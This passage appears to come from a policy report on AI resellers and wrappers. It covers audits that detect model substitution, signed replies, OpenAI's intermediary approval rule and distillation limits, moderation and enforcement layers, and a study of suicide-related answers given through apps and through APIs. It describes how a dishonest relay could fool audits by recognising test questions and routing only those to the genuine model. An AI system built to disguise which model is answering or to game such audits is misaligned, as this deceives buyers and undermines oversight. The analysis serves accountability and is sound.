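When the same older Qwen model came from its developer's own platform, API-TAIL almost never detected it in replies of ordinary length, even at a 25% swap. The bigger limitation is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot run the audit on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The developer could run it, as could a licensed host with suitable access. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics card.

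For closed models, an auditor's chance of detecting a swap depends on the substitute. Wu and colleagues simulated a 10% swap by mixing real replies. Their questions detected GLM-4.5-Flash standing in for Claude Opus 5 in 94.6% of simulations, but never detected GPT-6 Luna standing in for GPT-6 Astra. At a 25% swap, they detected Luna only 4% of the time. These rates are probably optimistic, because the team selected the questions using the same substitutes. Fang and colleagues estimate that two rounds of KBF detect 95% of resellers once the swapped share reaches 15% to 34% for a cheap substitute, or 22% to 55% for one of similar quality. A reseller who stays below those levels and picks a close relative of the advertised model has a good chance of escaping detection, but swapping one reply in ten saves at most a tenth of what the reseller pays for the model.

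### After the official endpoint closes

Retiring a model takes away the reference that these tests compare a reseller's outputs against. This is an inference from how the tests work, since the studies don't discuss shutdowns. Wang and colleagues state that their test cannot be used on a closed model without a trusted reference. OpenAI's standard API will stop providing one for GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, anyone without dedicated capacity or an unmodified copy on Azure will need outputs saved before the shutdown.

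A test can use saved outputs as its reference. Gao and colleagues note that the reference can be the same API at an earlier time, although they had in mind a service that might be changing. KBF compares a relay with stored answers. Fang's team checked 11 live models against answers up to 179 days old, and ten still matched. A dated snapshot should match its stored answers at least as well, since its weights don't change.

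A useful archive would record the exact snapshot, the date, the settings and the full prompts, with many replies to each prompt. It would also need a second batch, collected separately, to show how much the genuine model's replies vary. Old ChatGPT conversations would make a poor archive because they usually contain only one reply to each message, and the app added instructions and memories that the buyer can't recreate on a relay. The chance to collect a useful archive for the chat-tuned chatgpt-4o-latest ended in February 2026.

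An archive also becomes less useful once resellers can recognise its questions. A relay that recognises a test question can send it to the genuine model, or replay a recorded answer, and serve a cheaper model to everyone else. In one of AgentProv's experiments, a small model trained to copy a larger one's tool choices passed on the tasks it had trained on and failed on new ones. Auditors can normally catch this by writing new questions and putting them to the genuine model too. After a shutdown they can't get its answers to new questions, so they have to keep some of the archive secret and use it sparingly. Publishing the archive would let more people run tests, but would also give resellers the answers.

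Some checks would work without any archive. OpenAI released the last GPT-4o snapshot in November 2024, so it cannot have learned from training who won the Super Bowl in February 2026. If a service called GPT-4o knows the result with web search turned off, the buyer is either talking to a newer model or reading text that the operator has added. Not knowing the result would not confirm that the model is GPT-4o, because many other old models would not know it either.

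Google answers requests for gemini-2.5-flash with a newer model. A relay that forwards those requests unchanged would pass a comparison with the official API, even though the buyer would not be getting Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests can show that a reseller serves the same model as the developer does today, but not that it is the model named.

### Signed records instead of statistics

With all these methods, the tester has to guess the model from its behaviour because the reply carries no proof of its origin. The developer could supply that proof with a digital signature. For each reply, its server would create a short record of the request, the model, the answer and the number of tokens, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A relay could pass the record along but could not forge one for a different model, and an edited answer would not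 match the record.

If the signature covers only the answer, a relay can add hidden instructions to the request and still deliver the result with a valid signature. Wu and colleagues point out that signing an answer does not verify the bill, and that a signed token count may be wrong. They want records to cover the requested model, tool permissions, any disclosed additions to the prompt and each category of token charged, and to separate the developer's output from later changes.

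Another proposal is to run the relay's forwarding software inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can give evidence of which program it is running. The customer's computer would check this evidence, called an attestation, before sending any readable text. This would limit what the relay's operator can do with the message as it passes through, but would not by itself show which model answered.

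Both approaches need cooperation that buyers can't get today, and the ordinary relay interfaces that Wu and colleagues tested offered neither. Some relays display badges that say "model verification passed", and some websites test and rank relays. Wu's team found that the public descriptions of the ranking sites they reviewed lacked the validation data needed to treat a score as proof of a model's identity.

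Developers have reasons for and against providing signatures. Signatures would let a licensed reseller show that its product is genuine, and would expose sellers who damage a model's reputation by serving something worse under its name. But they would also let an unauthorised relay prove that its stolen or resold access reaches the real Claude. A developer could make signatures less useful to relays by including an account code in each record, so that a relay's customers could report the account and have it closed, but the relay would then have a strong reason to remove the records.

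Signatures can verify a retired model without a reference to compare against, which no behavioural test can do. If Microsoft signed the replies from a GPT-4o deployment still running on Azure, a wrapper's customers could check that they had the original even after OpenAI closed its own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues make the more modest proposal that developers run a lightweight service for checking a model's identity. OpenAI would have to keep that service open for GPT-4o after 14 January to help the people most likely to be sold an imitation.

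## What developers' contracts require and what intermediaries' terms say

A signed reply from GPT-4o would show a wrapper's customer which model answered, but not whose rules governed the conversation. Those rules come from a chain of contracts in which each company usually deals only with its own supplier and customers. The homework company from the earlier example has a contract with OpenAI and another with the student who asks about the rifle, or with the student's school. OpenAI and the student have no contract covering the software. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so OpenAI can't sue the student for breaching its agreement with the homework company, and the student can't claim anything OpenAI promised that company.

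If the homework company rents the model through a router, OpenAI may have no contract with that company either. OpenAI's rules then bind the student only if the router imposes them on the homework company and the homework company passes them on. Developers try to ensure this with flow-down clauses, which require an intermediary to bind its own users to the developer's rules.

Some wrapper users have a contract with the developer. Subscribers to gpt4oll's $4 plan use their own OpenAI keys, so they are OpenAI's customers and gpt4oll only supplies the interface.

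### OpenAI's terms for API customers

Businesses that use the API accept OpenAI's Services Agreement, which OpenAI also publishes as its Business Terms. Under the May 2025 version, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its application. The customer may not resell or lease access to the account, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI's November 2023 terms already included the resale ban (OpenAI, 2023). According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI last revised the agreement on 1 December 2025, and an edit in May 2026 changed only the header.

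OpenAI gives customers the right to build its services into their own applications and offer those applications to users, so a wrapper that sells subscriptions is not reselling access. The homework company sells software that needs a model, whereas someone who lets strangers send any request through an OpenAI account is selling access to the account. The agreement also mentions invoices from a "Customer's reseller", so OpenAI evidently authorises some resale.

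The ban on transferring keys is harder to apply. On a strict reading, a gpt4oll subscriber who pastes a personal key into the site has transferred it to a third party. OpenAI more likely meant to stop the trade in keys, since many tools ask customers to supply their own, but the May 2025 wording makes no exception for such tools.

If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. This works well when an employer has bought ChatGPT for its staff, because OpenAI runs the staff accounts. But a wrapper's users log in to the wrapper instead. Unless the wrapper sends OpenAI safety identifiers, OpenAI's main remaining option is to limit or suspend the wrapper's own access, which also affects users who did nothing wrong.

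OpenAI mostly lets customers decide how to pass its rules on to their users. The agreement forbids customers to let their users violate OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, adds that customers must ensure their users follow the API documentation. Neither document requires a wrapper to copy the usage policy into its own terms. But customers who use OpenAI's feature for creating synthetic voices from a text description must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their users to do so too.

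The May 2025 version of the agreement also bars each party from putting the other's name or logo on its website, or saying anything publicly about their relationship, without written permission. Such clauses are a common way to stop small customers from implying an endorsement, but a wrapper that wanted to tell users "OpenAI processes your messages" would have to consider whether it needed permission first.

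### Who pays when something goes wrong

Under the May 2025 agreement, customers indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims related to their applications, which means they promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs and damages from those claims. If the student's parents sued OpenAI over an answer in the homework software, the homework company would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

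OpenAI's contract normally limits each side's total liability to the other to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit does not apply to indemnities. If the homework company pays OpenAI $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000 for an ordinary failure of the service, but could owe OpenAI millions in indemnities after a lawsuit. In practice, OpenAI could collect only what the company or its insurer could pay.

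OpenAI also supplies the service "as is", apart from a promise that it will work broadly as documented. Neither side owes the other indirect damages such as lost profits, and ConductAtlas found this exclusion still in place in August 2026. Under the May 2025 version of the terms, a customer who breaks the restrictions on use, for instance by trading API keys, loses this protection.

In return, OpenAI indemnifies API customers against some claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Under the November 2026 service terms, a customer loses this cover if it or its users ignored relevant safety or filtering features, or if the output was modified or combined with products that OpenAI didn't supply. A wrapper nearly always combines the output with its own product, so its operator may have less protection than they expect. The indemnity wouldn't cover a claim that the chatbot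 had harmed someone.

### The approval rule of November 2026

The approval rule is part of a usage policy that OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 and put into effect on 20 November. The rule covers any "model-access intermediary platform" and any other service that lets third parties access OpenAI's models directly. An application does not need approval solely because it uses a model to power its features.

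The policy does not define "directly", and most of the difficulty lies in that word.

A router is the clearest case. OpenRouter's enterprise terms describe its product as a "unified AI Model aggregator platform", which is nearly what OpenAI's rule covers. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* announced a similar service, with more than 350 models from six providers on one bill, and presented it as a partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. OpenAI's policy has no exemption for existing partners, although their contracts may already include the required approval.

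It is less clear whether the wording covers some gateways. A company that installs gateway software for its own employees probably isn't serving third parties. A service that forwards requests using each customer's own OpenAI key does serve third parties, so the wording could include it, even though those customers already have direct access and have accepted OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI can already identify and block each of them.

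The maker of a companion app normally needs no approval, because the model powers a feature of the product. This is the case when a woman talks to Max through an app that supplies his personality, his memory of her tomatoes and a picture of him. Because of the word "solely", if the same company also sold other developers a connection to the underlying model, it would need approval for that part of the business.

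Chat sites that offer a menu of models are the hardest to classify. A user of Poe or gpt4oll picks a model by name, types a message and gets that model's answer. The site's owner could argue that search, file uploads and saved conversations make it an application with its own features. OpenAI could reply that customers come for the model and that these features are incidental. OpenAI seems to have the better argument when the site adds no instructions of its own and advertises itself by the model's name, but adding a persona and a few tools could give the site the better argument.

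This gives sites an incentive to tell customers less about the model they are using. A site that advertises a dated GPT-4o snapshot looks like an intermediary, but it would look like an application if it put the same snapshot behind an invented character. It would then face less scrutiny, even though the users of such character sites may be more vulnerable. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing examples of borderline services.

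### A partial return to application review

OpenAI used to examine what its customers built. The changelog attached to the usage policy records the change over five years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts are not allowed |
| 12 March 2021 | It adds detailed requirements for individual kinds of use |
| 9 March 2022 | It reorganises the rules under the heading "App Review" |
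| 25 October 2022 | Developers no longer have to wait for approval after submitting an application |
| 9 November 2022 | They no longer have to register applications; OpenAI relies on automated and manual monitoring |
| 29 October 2025 | One set of policies applies to all OpenAI's products and services |
| 21 October 2026 | OpenAI announces approval for model-access intermediaries, from 20 November |

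OpenAI ended registration three weeks before it launched ChatGPT. It could review each product when few companies used the API, but doing so would have been very slow with the number that came later. With monitoring, a customer can start at once, and OpenAI intervenes only when something looks wrong. But OpenAI may know little about a wrapper until its traffic attracts attention.

The 2026 rule brings back prior approval, but for a different group. In 2021 OpenAI asked what an application did, so it could have considered whether homework software suited teenagers or a companion app suited lonely people. Both products are exempt under the new rule, because OpenAI now asks who is passing on access and mainly reviews services whose customers are often developers.

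The rest of the policy does put some new responsibility on application makers. OpenAI's previous version, effective from October 2025, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a suitable professional involved. The new version bans building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without a professional, and bars anyone from stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A wrapper that presented Max as a qualified therapist would now break an explicit rule, whether or not there was an approval process.

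### The case for approval

OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post called *Broad access through consistent standards*, dated the day OpenAI published the rule. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), approved partners must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. Huxiu takes coordination to mean that a user banned from one approved service could not simply move to another.

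There is a good safety argument for requiring approval. An approved partner that knows its customers can remove a single abuser, whereas OpenAI might have to cut off the partner's whole account. Approval also lets OpenAI check whether the partner can do this before an incident occurs.

Coordination will be difficult. OpenAI can't tell who users are from their safety identifiers, as Huxiu explains, and a person can have a different identifier at each router. To recognise the same person, two services would need to share information such as an email address or payment record. That would reduce honest customers' privacy, and a determined abuser could still open an account with different details.

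Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a service that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It passed two million users by early July and processed 18.69 billion tokens on its busiest day. Customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't both offer anonymity and investigate individual customers. That may overstate the conflict, since a service can ban an account without knowing its owner's name. But the owner can return with a new wallet, so b.ai would struggle to keep anyone out.

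Approval does not directly stop a relay that runs on stolen accounts, since its operator is already breaking the terms and is unlikely to apply. It may still help indirectly, because once legitimate routers have approval, a service without it can less easily claim that its status was unclear.

### The competition objection

OpenAI sells access to its own models and now decides who else may sell it. A router's customer can switch from OpenAI to Claude or Gemini by changing the model's name in a request. A developer that decides which routers to approve could delay one that sends too many customers to its rivals, or use the review to learn about a competitor's business. Huxiu points out that an approved intermediary depends on its supplier for prices, customer information and risk standards.

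Huxiu argues that the approval rule could also protect the largest intermediaries, such as OpenRouter, from competition. OpenRouter raised money in May at a valuation of $1.3 billion, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for a reported $7.5 billion. It can afford compliance staff and probably already has the relationships it needs. A two-person start-up with a better product might have neither the money nor the relationships, which would be a particular problem if the review takes months.

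Huxiu adds a more cynical theory, which it partly labels as speculation. On this view, OpenAI could eliminate unauthorised sellers but prefers to recruit them because they reach customers it can't serve, take on small and risky accounts, and watch for distillation. The claim that OpenAI could eliminate them is hard to believe, because relays can replace banned accounts from another supplier. The claim that it shifts work to them is more plausible, because partners who must investigate violations take over some of OpenAI's costs.

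OpenAI can answer that suppliers commonly choose their distributors and that nobody has a general right to resell a service. It also has a real safety interest in knowing who uses its models. But these points leave open how it will keep commercial considerations out of its decisions. An intermediary might worry because OpenAI planned to end Cursor's contract, even though a later deal reversed that plan.

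Published criteria, a deadline and an independent appeal would answer much of the objection. The policy has none of these for intermediaries, though it lets people appeal enforcement decisions they think are mistaken. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promised that enforcement would be consistent, proportionate and based on documented conduct, and that it would reconsider a restriction if a service changed enough to resolve the original concern. It gave no detail about the mechanism.

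Nobody appears to have reported an approval or refusal under the rule in its first two weeks, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI is using it as a basic safety check or to choose its competitors' sales channels.

### New limits on training with outputs

The May 2025 agreement already prohibited customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's, with some exceptions. The November 2026 policy is much more detailed. It prohibits anyone from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce, prepare, select or supply training material for a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's models or services. That includes writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and filtering a dataset.

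These limits apply even to someone who never trains a model. A relay that sold its customers' conversations to a laboratory would be supplying training material. A chat site would be doing the same if it asked users to pick the better of two models' answers and sold their votes to a company building a rival model. The policy also covers outputs that someone obtained for ordinary purposes and later used for training.

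OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on the day the policy took effect, presents copying as both a safety and a commercial problem. The policy says that training on a model's outputs can transfer its abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible for dangerous skills, since a copy might learn how to find software flaws without learning when to refuse. OpenAI also has an obvious commercial interest in the rule, and the ban would apply even to a harmless rival with excellent safeguards.

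The limits affect people who want GPT-4o back. Someone who trains an open-weight model on years of conversations with Max is making a substitute for an OpenAI model, and may be breaking the policy even if they only run it on their own computer. OpenAI might have little reason to pursue one person, but a company selling the same thing would face a much greater risk of enforcement. GPT-4o's retirement doesn't obviously change this, because the policy covers alternatives to OpenAI's services as well as to particular models, and ChatGPT is still available.

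OpenAI expressly permits evaluation and benchmarking, so a buyer who tests relays can save GPT-4o's answers before January and compare a reseller's answers with them. Supplying those saved answers as training data for a rival model would break the rules. Auditors also need to choose their questions carefully, because the policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", which could cover harmful requests like those Zhang and colleagues sent.

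### How other companies divide responsibility

Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 barred customers from reselling its services without its express approval, so OpenAI's new rule follows an existing practice. Anthropic has recently focused more on who the final customer is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a usage policy update on 8 October, effective 12 November. The update bars use of Claude in unsupported regions, by organisations incorporated or headquartered there, and by organisations majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic described this as a clarification of its existing policy.

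An intermediary would find the ownership rule hard to apply. Suppose a software company in Singapore, 60% owned by investors in an unsupported region, buys access to Claude through an American router. The router's records show a Singaporean internet address and a valid card. It would have to ask about ownership to learn that the customer was excluded, and customers who buy $20 of credit don't expect such questions.

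The November 2021 version of Google's general API terms barred customers from building a product that works substantially like the API and offering it to third parties, which is what a router does. But Cloudflare sells Google's models under an agreement with Google, so a private contract can permit what the standard terms forbid. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell from a developer's public terms alone whether a particular reseller has permission.

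Google was also stricter about age. Its 2025 terms for the Gemini API prohibited services aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, so the homework company could not have used Gemini. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed minors to use its services with a parent's or guardian's consent. If the company switched developers, the student could gain or lose the service even if the software's own rules stayed the same.

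Cloud platforms can add restrictions too. In 2024, Microsoft's code of conduct for Azure's OpenAI service prohibited erotic and romantic chatbots. If Microsoft still applies that rule, a romantic companion chatbot would break it by using Azure to stay on GPT-4o after OpenAI's shutdown of the model, even if the account's owner still has access to it.

Intermediaries differ in how they pass on the developer's rules. Databricks, a data platform, keeps a copy of OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy in its documentation. Customers can read the copy easily, but it becomes outdated when OpenAI changes the original. OpenRouter's acceptable use policy instead incorporates the model providers' terms, as ConductAtlas recorded in September 2026. A change to those terms can therefore bind OpenRouter's customers even if OpenRouter's own policy stays the same.

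Incorporation keeps the rules current, but a customer who tries ten models may have to follow several developers' policies, and few people will read them all. Because OpenRouter switches providers after an error, a customer may not know in advance whose terms will apply.

| Subject | OpenAI's position | A contrasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted content | One list of banned uses for all its services (20 November 2026) | Anthropic also excludes customers by region and ownership (12 November 2026) |
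| Age | Minors need a parent's or guardian's consent (May 2025), and nobody may expose them to unsuitable content (20 November 2026) | Google barred Gemini API services likely to attract under-18s (2025) |
| Flow-down | Customers must ensure that users follow the API documentation (13 November 2026) | OpenRouter incorporates upstream providers' terms (September 2026) |
| Disclaimers | The service comes largely "as is" (May 2025) | just4o.chat asks users to accept psychological risks (2026) |
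| Indemnity | Customers cover claims about their applications (May 2025); OpenAI covers some claims about outputs (13 November 2026) | Anthropic also covered some intellectual property claims (June 2025) |

### The risks that just4o.chat asks users to accept

The contracts between businesses mostly cover money, data and misuse. By contrast, just4o.chat, one of the sites that courted GPT-4o's former users, asks users in section 3.2 of its terms to accept personal risks that include manipulation and dependency.

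These are the same harms that critics attribute to GPT-4o. The site deserves credit for naming them, since many companion products advertise warmth and say little about the risks. An adult who has read the warning and still prefers the old model has made a more informed choice than someone who hasn't read it. But users give their consent when they sign up, while dependency develops later and can make it harder to leave. Many users will also accept the terms without reading them.

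A user's acceptance of the site's terms doesn't change what the site owes OpenAI, which is not a party to them. OpenAI's usage policy forbids using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A warning that a model may be manipulative does not prove that the operator is using it to manipulate people, because a model can flatter users without being told to. The case against the operator would be stronger if it instructed the model to discourage users from leaving, or ignored clear signs of harm.

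The indemnity gives a site like this a practical reason to want such a clause. If it buys GPT-4o under OpenAI's standard agreement and a user sues OpenAI over a conversation there, the site may have to pay OpenAI's costs without limit. It can't negotiate that risk away with a much larger supplier, but it can ask each subscriber to accept the risk of harm in advance. A court might not enforce that acceptance, but if it did, the subscriber would bear the loss despite being the least able to judge how GPT-4o might affect them.

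## Who moderates when an intermediary stands in between

A user who accepts just4o.chat's warning about dependency may still need somebody to notice if a conversation turns dangerous. Four checks can apply to a message sent through a wrapper: the wrapper's own filter, which is the only entirely optional check; the developer's classifiers, which are programs that sort text by risk; the model's trained refusals; and a later review of stored conversations.

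| Check | Is it compulsory? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary's own filter | No | The intermediary |
| Developer's classifiers | Yes, but coverage varies by model and by type of API | The developer; the intermediary may get an error or a warning |
| Model's refusals | Yes, within the range that a system prompt can shift | The user and the intermediary |
| Review of stored conversations | By default, but some customers get exemptions | The developer; the intermediary may get a warning |

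### The intermediary's filter

OpenAI gives its API customers a free moderation tool that scores a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, including self-harm and violence, and adds an overall flag. A wrapper can request these scores along with the model's reply, but OpenAI says the model still answers normally and the scores arrive only once the answer is complete. If the wrapper displays words as the model produces them, the user may have read the whole reply before the scores arrive. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag just by discussing the harm, and tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

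A contributor to the thread *New feature* on OpenAI's developer forum objected that scores delivered this way protect the customer from the model's output but not from OpenAI, because the flagged message has already reached the model. The wrapper can avoid this by waiting for the moderation tool's result before sending the message to the model.

The general tool has no setting for the user's age and would probably not flag a sixteen-year-old's question about how a hunting rifle works. In March 2026 OpenAI published separate teen-safety policies in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. These are written instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text according to whatever policy it is given. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. The homework company could run this model itself and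 add a rule about weapons.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that applications make users log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It also recommends testing the product with hostile messages and giving users a way to report problems. OpenAI's guide *Build with child safety in mind* holds developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law, but describes its recommendations as a starting point, not "a universal standard of care".

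### The developer's classifiers and the model's refusals

OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, its Codex programming tool and the API. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the user may wait longer for an answer, or get none if the check finds that the model can't provide one safely.

OpenAI has also said it runs classifiers on API traffic to help protect minors, but it hasn't published how they work. They could plausibly detect sexual content about a child, but they can't detect from an ordinary question about rifles that the person asking is a teenager.

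Coverage can also depend on how a wrapper connects to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for agents (models that take actions for a user) that may have misunderstood their instructions, for instance before they delete data. It does not look for abuse by users. The system covers requests to certain models through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions API, so two wrappers could sell the same model with different protection because their programmers chose different interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a ChatGPT user can sometimes review the findings and let a paused chat continue, but a conversation that the system stops in the API cannot resume.

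The model's refusals work through any interface, but a refusal is just text and doesn't alert anybody. If Max declines to discuss suicide methods, his user sees the refusal, but the companion company learns about it only by reading the conversation or running a filter.

### How OpenAI escalates

OpenAI has published an enforcement process for API customers, which it introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk level. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

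A safety identifier lets OpenAI act against a single user. OpenAI may first delay replies to that user while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks the identifier completely, and says it currently has no way to unblock one. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, identifiers for products in which individual users talk to a model.

The process is narrow in scope. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers over risky or suspicious biology or chemistry activity. The page describes the steps for GPT-5, but its sample code uses a GPT-6.1 model, so newer models are presumably included. The page doesn't mention GPT-4o, so a companion site that sells GPT-4o may never encounter this process, although OpenAI can still suspend the site under its general rules.

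OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar procedure for its specialised models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If a customer provides identifiers for its individual users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the customer's whole organisation may temporarily lose access.

### One offender among 10,000 users

Suppose a wrapper has 10,000 users on one OpenAI account, and each sends about 20 messages a day. One of them starts sending 50 requests a day for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Those requests make up 0.025% of the wrapper's 200,000 daily messages. OpenAI does not say whether its thresholds depend on the number of risky requests or their share of traffic, so the wrapper's operator can't predict when it will get a warning.

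Without identifiers, the warning concerns the wrapper's whole account, and the wrapper has about a week to find one person among 10,000. It can search its saved conversations, if it has any, or match the errors to its own records. If it keeps no records, or nobody reads the email, all 10,000 users lose access to the model. The offender can join another wrapper, and OpenAI would have no identifier to connect the two accounts.

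If a wrapper sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, which it can derive from an email address or account number, OpenAI can block the offender's identifier without cutting off the other 9,999 users. OpenAI can also notify the wrapper about that identifier, so the wrapper knows which account to investigate.

The offender may then register again with a different email address and receive a new code. OpenAI tells customers to prevent this and warns that the organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. If the offender returns four times and is blocked each time, OpenAI would see five blocked users at the same company and might reasonably conclude that the wrapper has a wider problem. If the wrapper asks only for an email address, the offender may be back within minutes. Requiring a payment card can make returning harder.

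Identifiers also have drawbacks for honest users. They let OpenAI connect one person's requests over time, even without knowing the person's name. If OpenAI blocks a biology student by mistake and can't undo the block, the student has a serious problem. Even without a block, warnings can be hard to act on. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a Codex user complained that OpenAI's reply to an appeal didn't identify the prompt behind the warning. A wrapper's operator would find that even more frustrating, because someone else wrote the prompt.

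### Review afterwards and its exemptions

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to investigate abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

Customers can apply for two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the content of conversations out of the logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Zero Data Retention does the same and also prevents some API features from saving conversations. Exempt customers take responsibility for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps possible matches for manual review.

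Checking one exchange at a time can miss a risk that builds up slowly. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Neither question would necessarily look alarming by itself.

Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. It considers retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

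OpenAI did not follow, and instead announced a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the conversation.

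This suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, because the bank and OpenAI both want to stop the misuse. It protects less well against a wrapper that attracts customers by tolerating misuse, since the wrapper would hold the evidence. OpenAI can still act on the signal alone, but is then more likely to punish someone innocent. OpenAI has also kept the right to withdraw an exemption for particular models, and its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag in cases of severe risk.

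### Cloud platforms and routers

Microsoft makes a similar trade between privacy and accuracy on Azure. It says abuse detection may be less accurate for customers who have had human review removed. It notifies these customers of potential abuse and advises them to be ready to respond, or their service may be interrupted. OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts sent to Azure, so a person it has blocked from its own API may have no record with Microsoft.

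*AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, from the web hosting company Vercel, describes how a router can let model providers tell individual users apart. An application can attach a code for the user to each request, and Vercel forwards it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the format each expects. The code also reaches the host if Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex serves the model. If Vercel switches to another provider after an error, it sends the same code there.

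Vercel can forward only what the application supplies. Even if the application supplies a code, a fallback from OpenAI to Azure moves the user from one company's enforcement to another's, and Vercel describes no exchange of records between them.

### Protections that stay in ChatGPT

| Protection | What ChatGPT does | What an API customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and uses the teen settings when unsure | No estimate; the application must ask or check |
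| Parental controls | Let a parent link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and turn off memory | Nothing, unless the application builds its own |
| Alerts to parents | Notify a parent in rare cases, after trained reviewers see signs of serious self-harm | No linked parent to notify |
| Crisis resources | Direct people in distress to help near them | Whatever the model suggests by itself, plus anything the application adds |
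| Routing of sensitive chats | Moves signs of acute distress to another model | No published equivalent |

Age prediction and parental controls are the clearest examples of safeguards that don't carry over to another company's app, since OpenAI ties them to ChatGPT. Alerts to parents depend on linked ChatGPT accounts, so they can't work in that app. Crisis resources are partly an exception, since a model can recommend a helpline even if the app has no feature for this.

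Routing is the least certain case. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT moved sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, or in some cases to GPT-5 Instant, and that mental health experts had guided the change. It did not mention the API, where customers choose the model by name. Someone who resented these switches may prefer a GPT-4o wrapper for that reason, but would then stay with GPT-4o when OpenAI thought another model would respond better.

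Some of ChatGPT's treatment of teenagers may carry over to apps that use OpenAI's API. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. If OpenAI trained a model on these principles, a homework app might benefit from them by stating in its system prompt that the user is sixteen. But OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists extra "model instructions" for teenagers in ChatGPT, which suggests that at least part of the difference comes from text that ChatGPT adds to the conversation. API customers would have to write that text themselves.

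### What the tests found

No published study appears to have tested the same model in its developer's app and in a range of wrappers. The closest, *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama in their consumer apps and through direct API access. In February and March 2026, the researchers sent each model 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They sent each question 100 times by each route, which produced 30,000 replies across the five models. They measured how often a model answered directly, with specific information, instead of refusing, giving only general safety language or pointing to a crisis service.

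| Questions | Direct answers in the app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The overall rates are hard to judge, because a direct answer to a low-risk question may be the most helpful one. The very high-risk questions matter more, and the rate of direct answers to them rose from about one in 22 to one in four. GPT-4o mini classified the replies without knowing which route they came from. The published version, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, reports that GPT-4o mini agreed with human coders on 289 of 300 replies, so classification errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

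The study cannot show which part of the apps caused the difference. Hidden instructions, filters and a switch to another model could all have contributed. The study tested the bare API, which resembles a wrapper that adds no protection of its own. A careful wrapper could do better than the consumer app, and a companion app instructed to agree with its user could do worse than the bare API.

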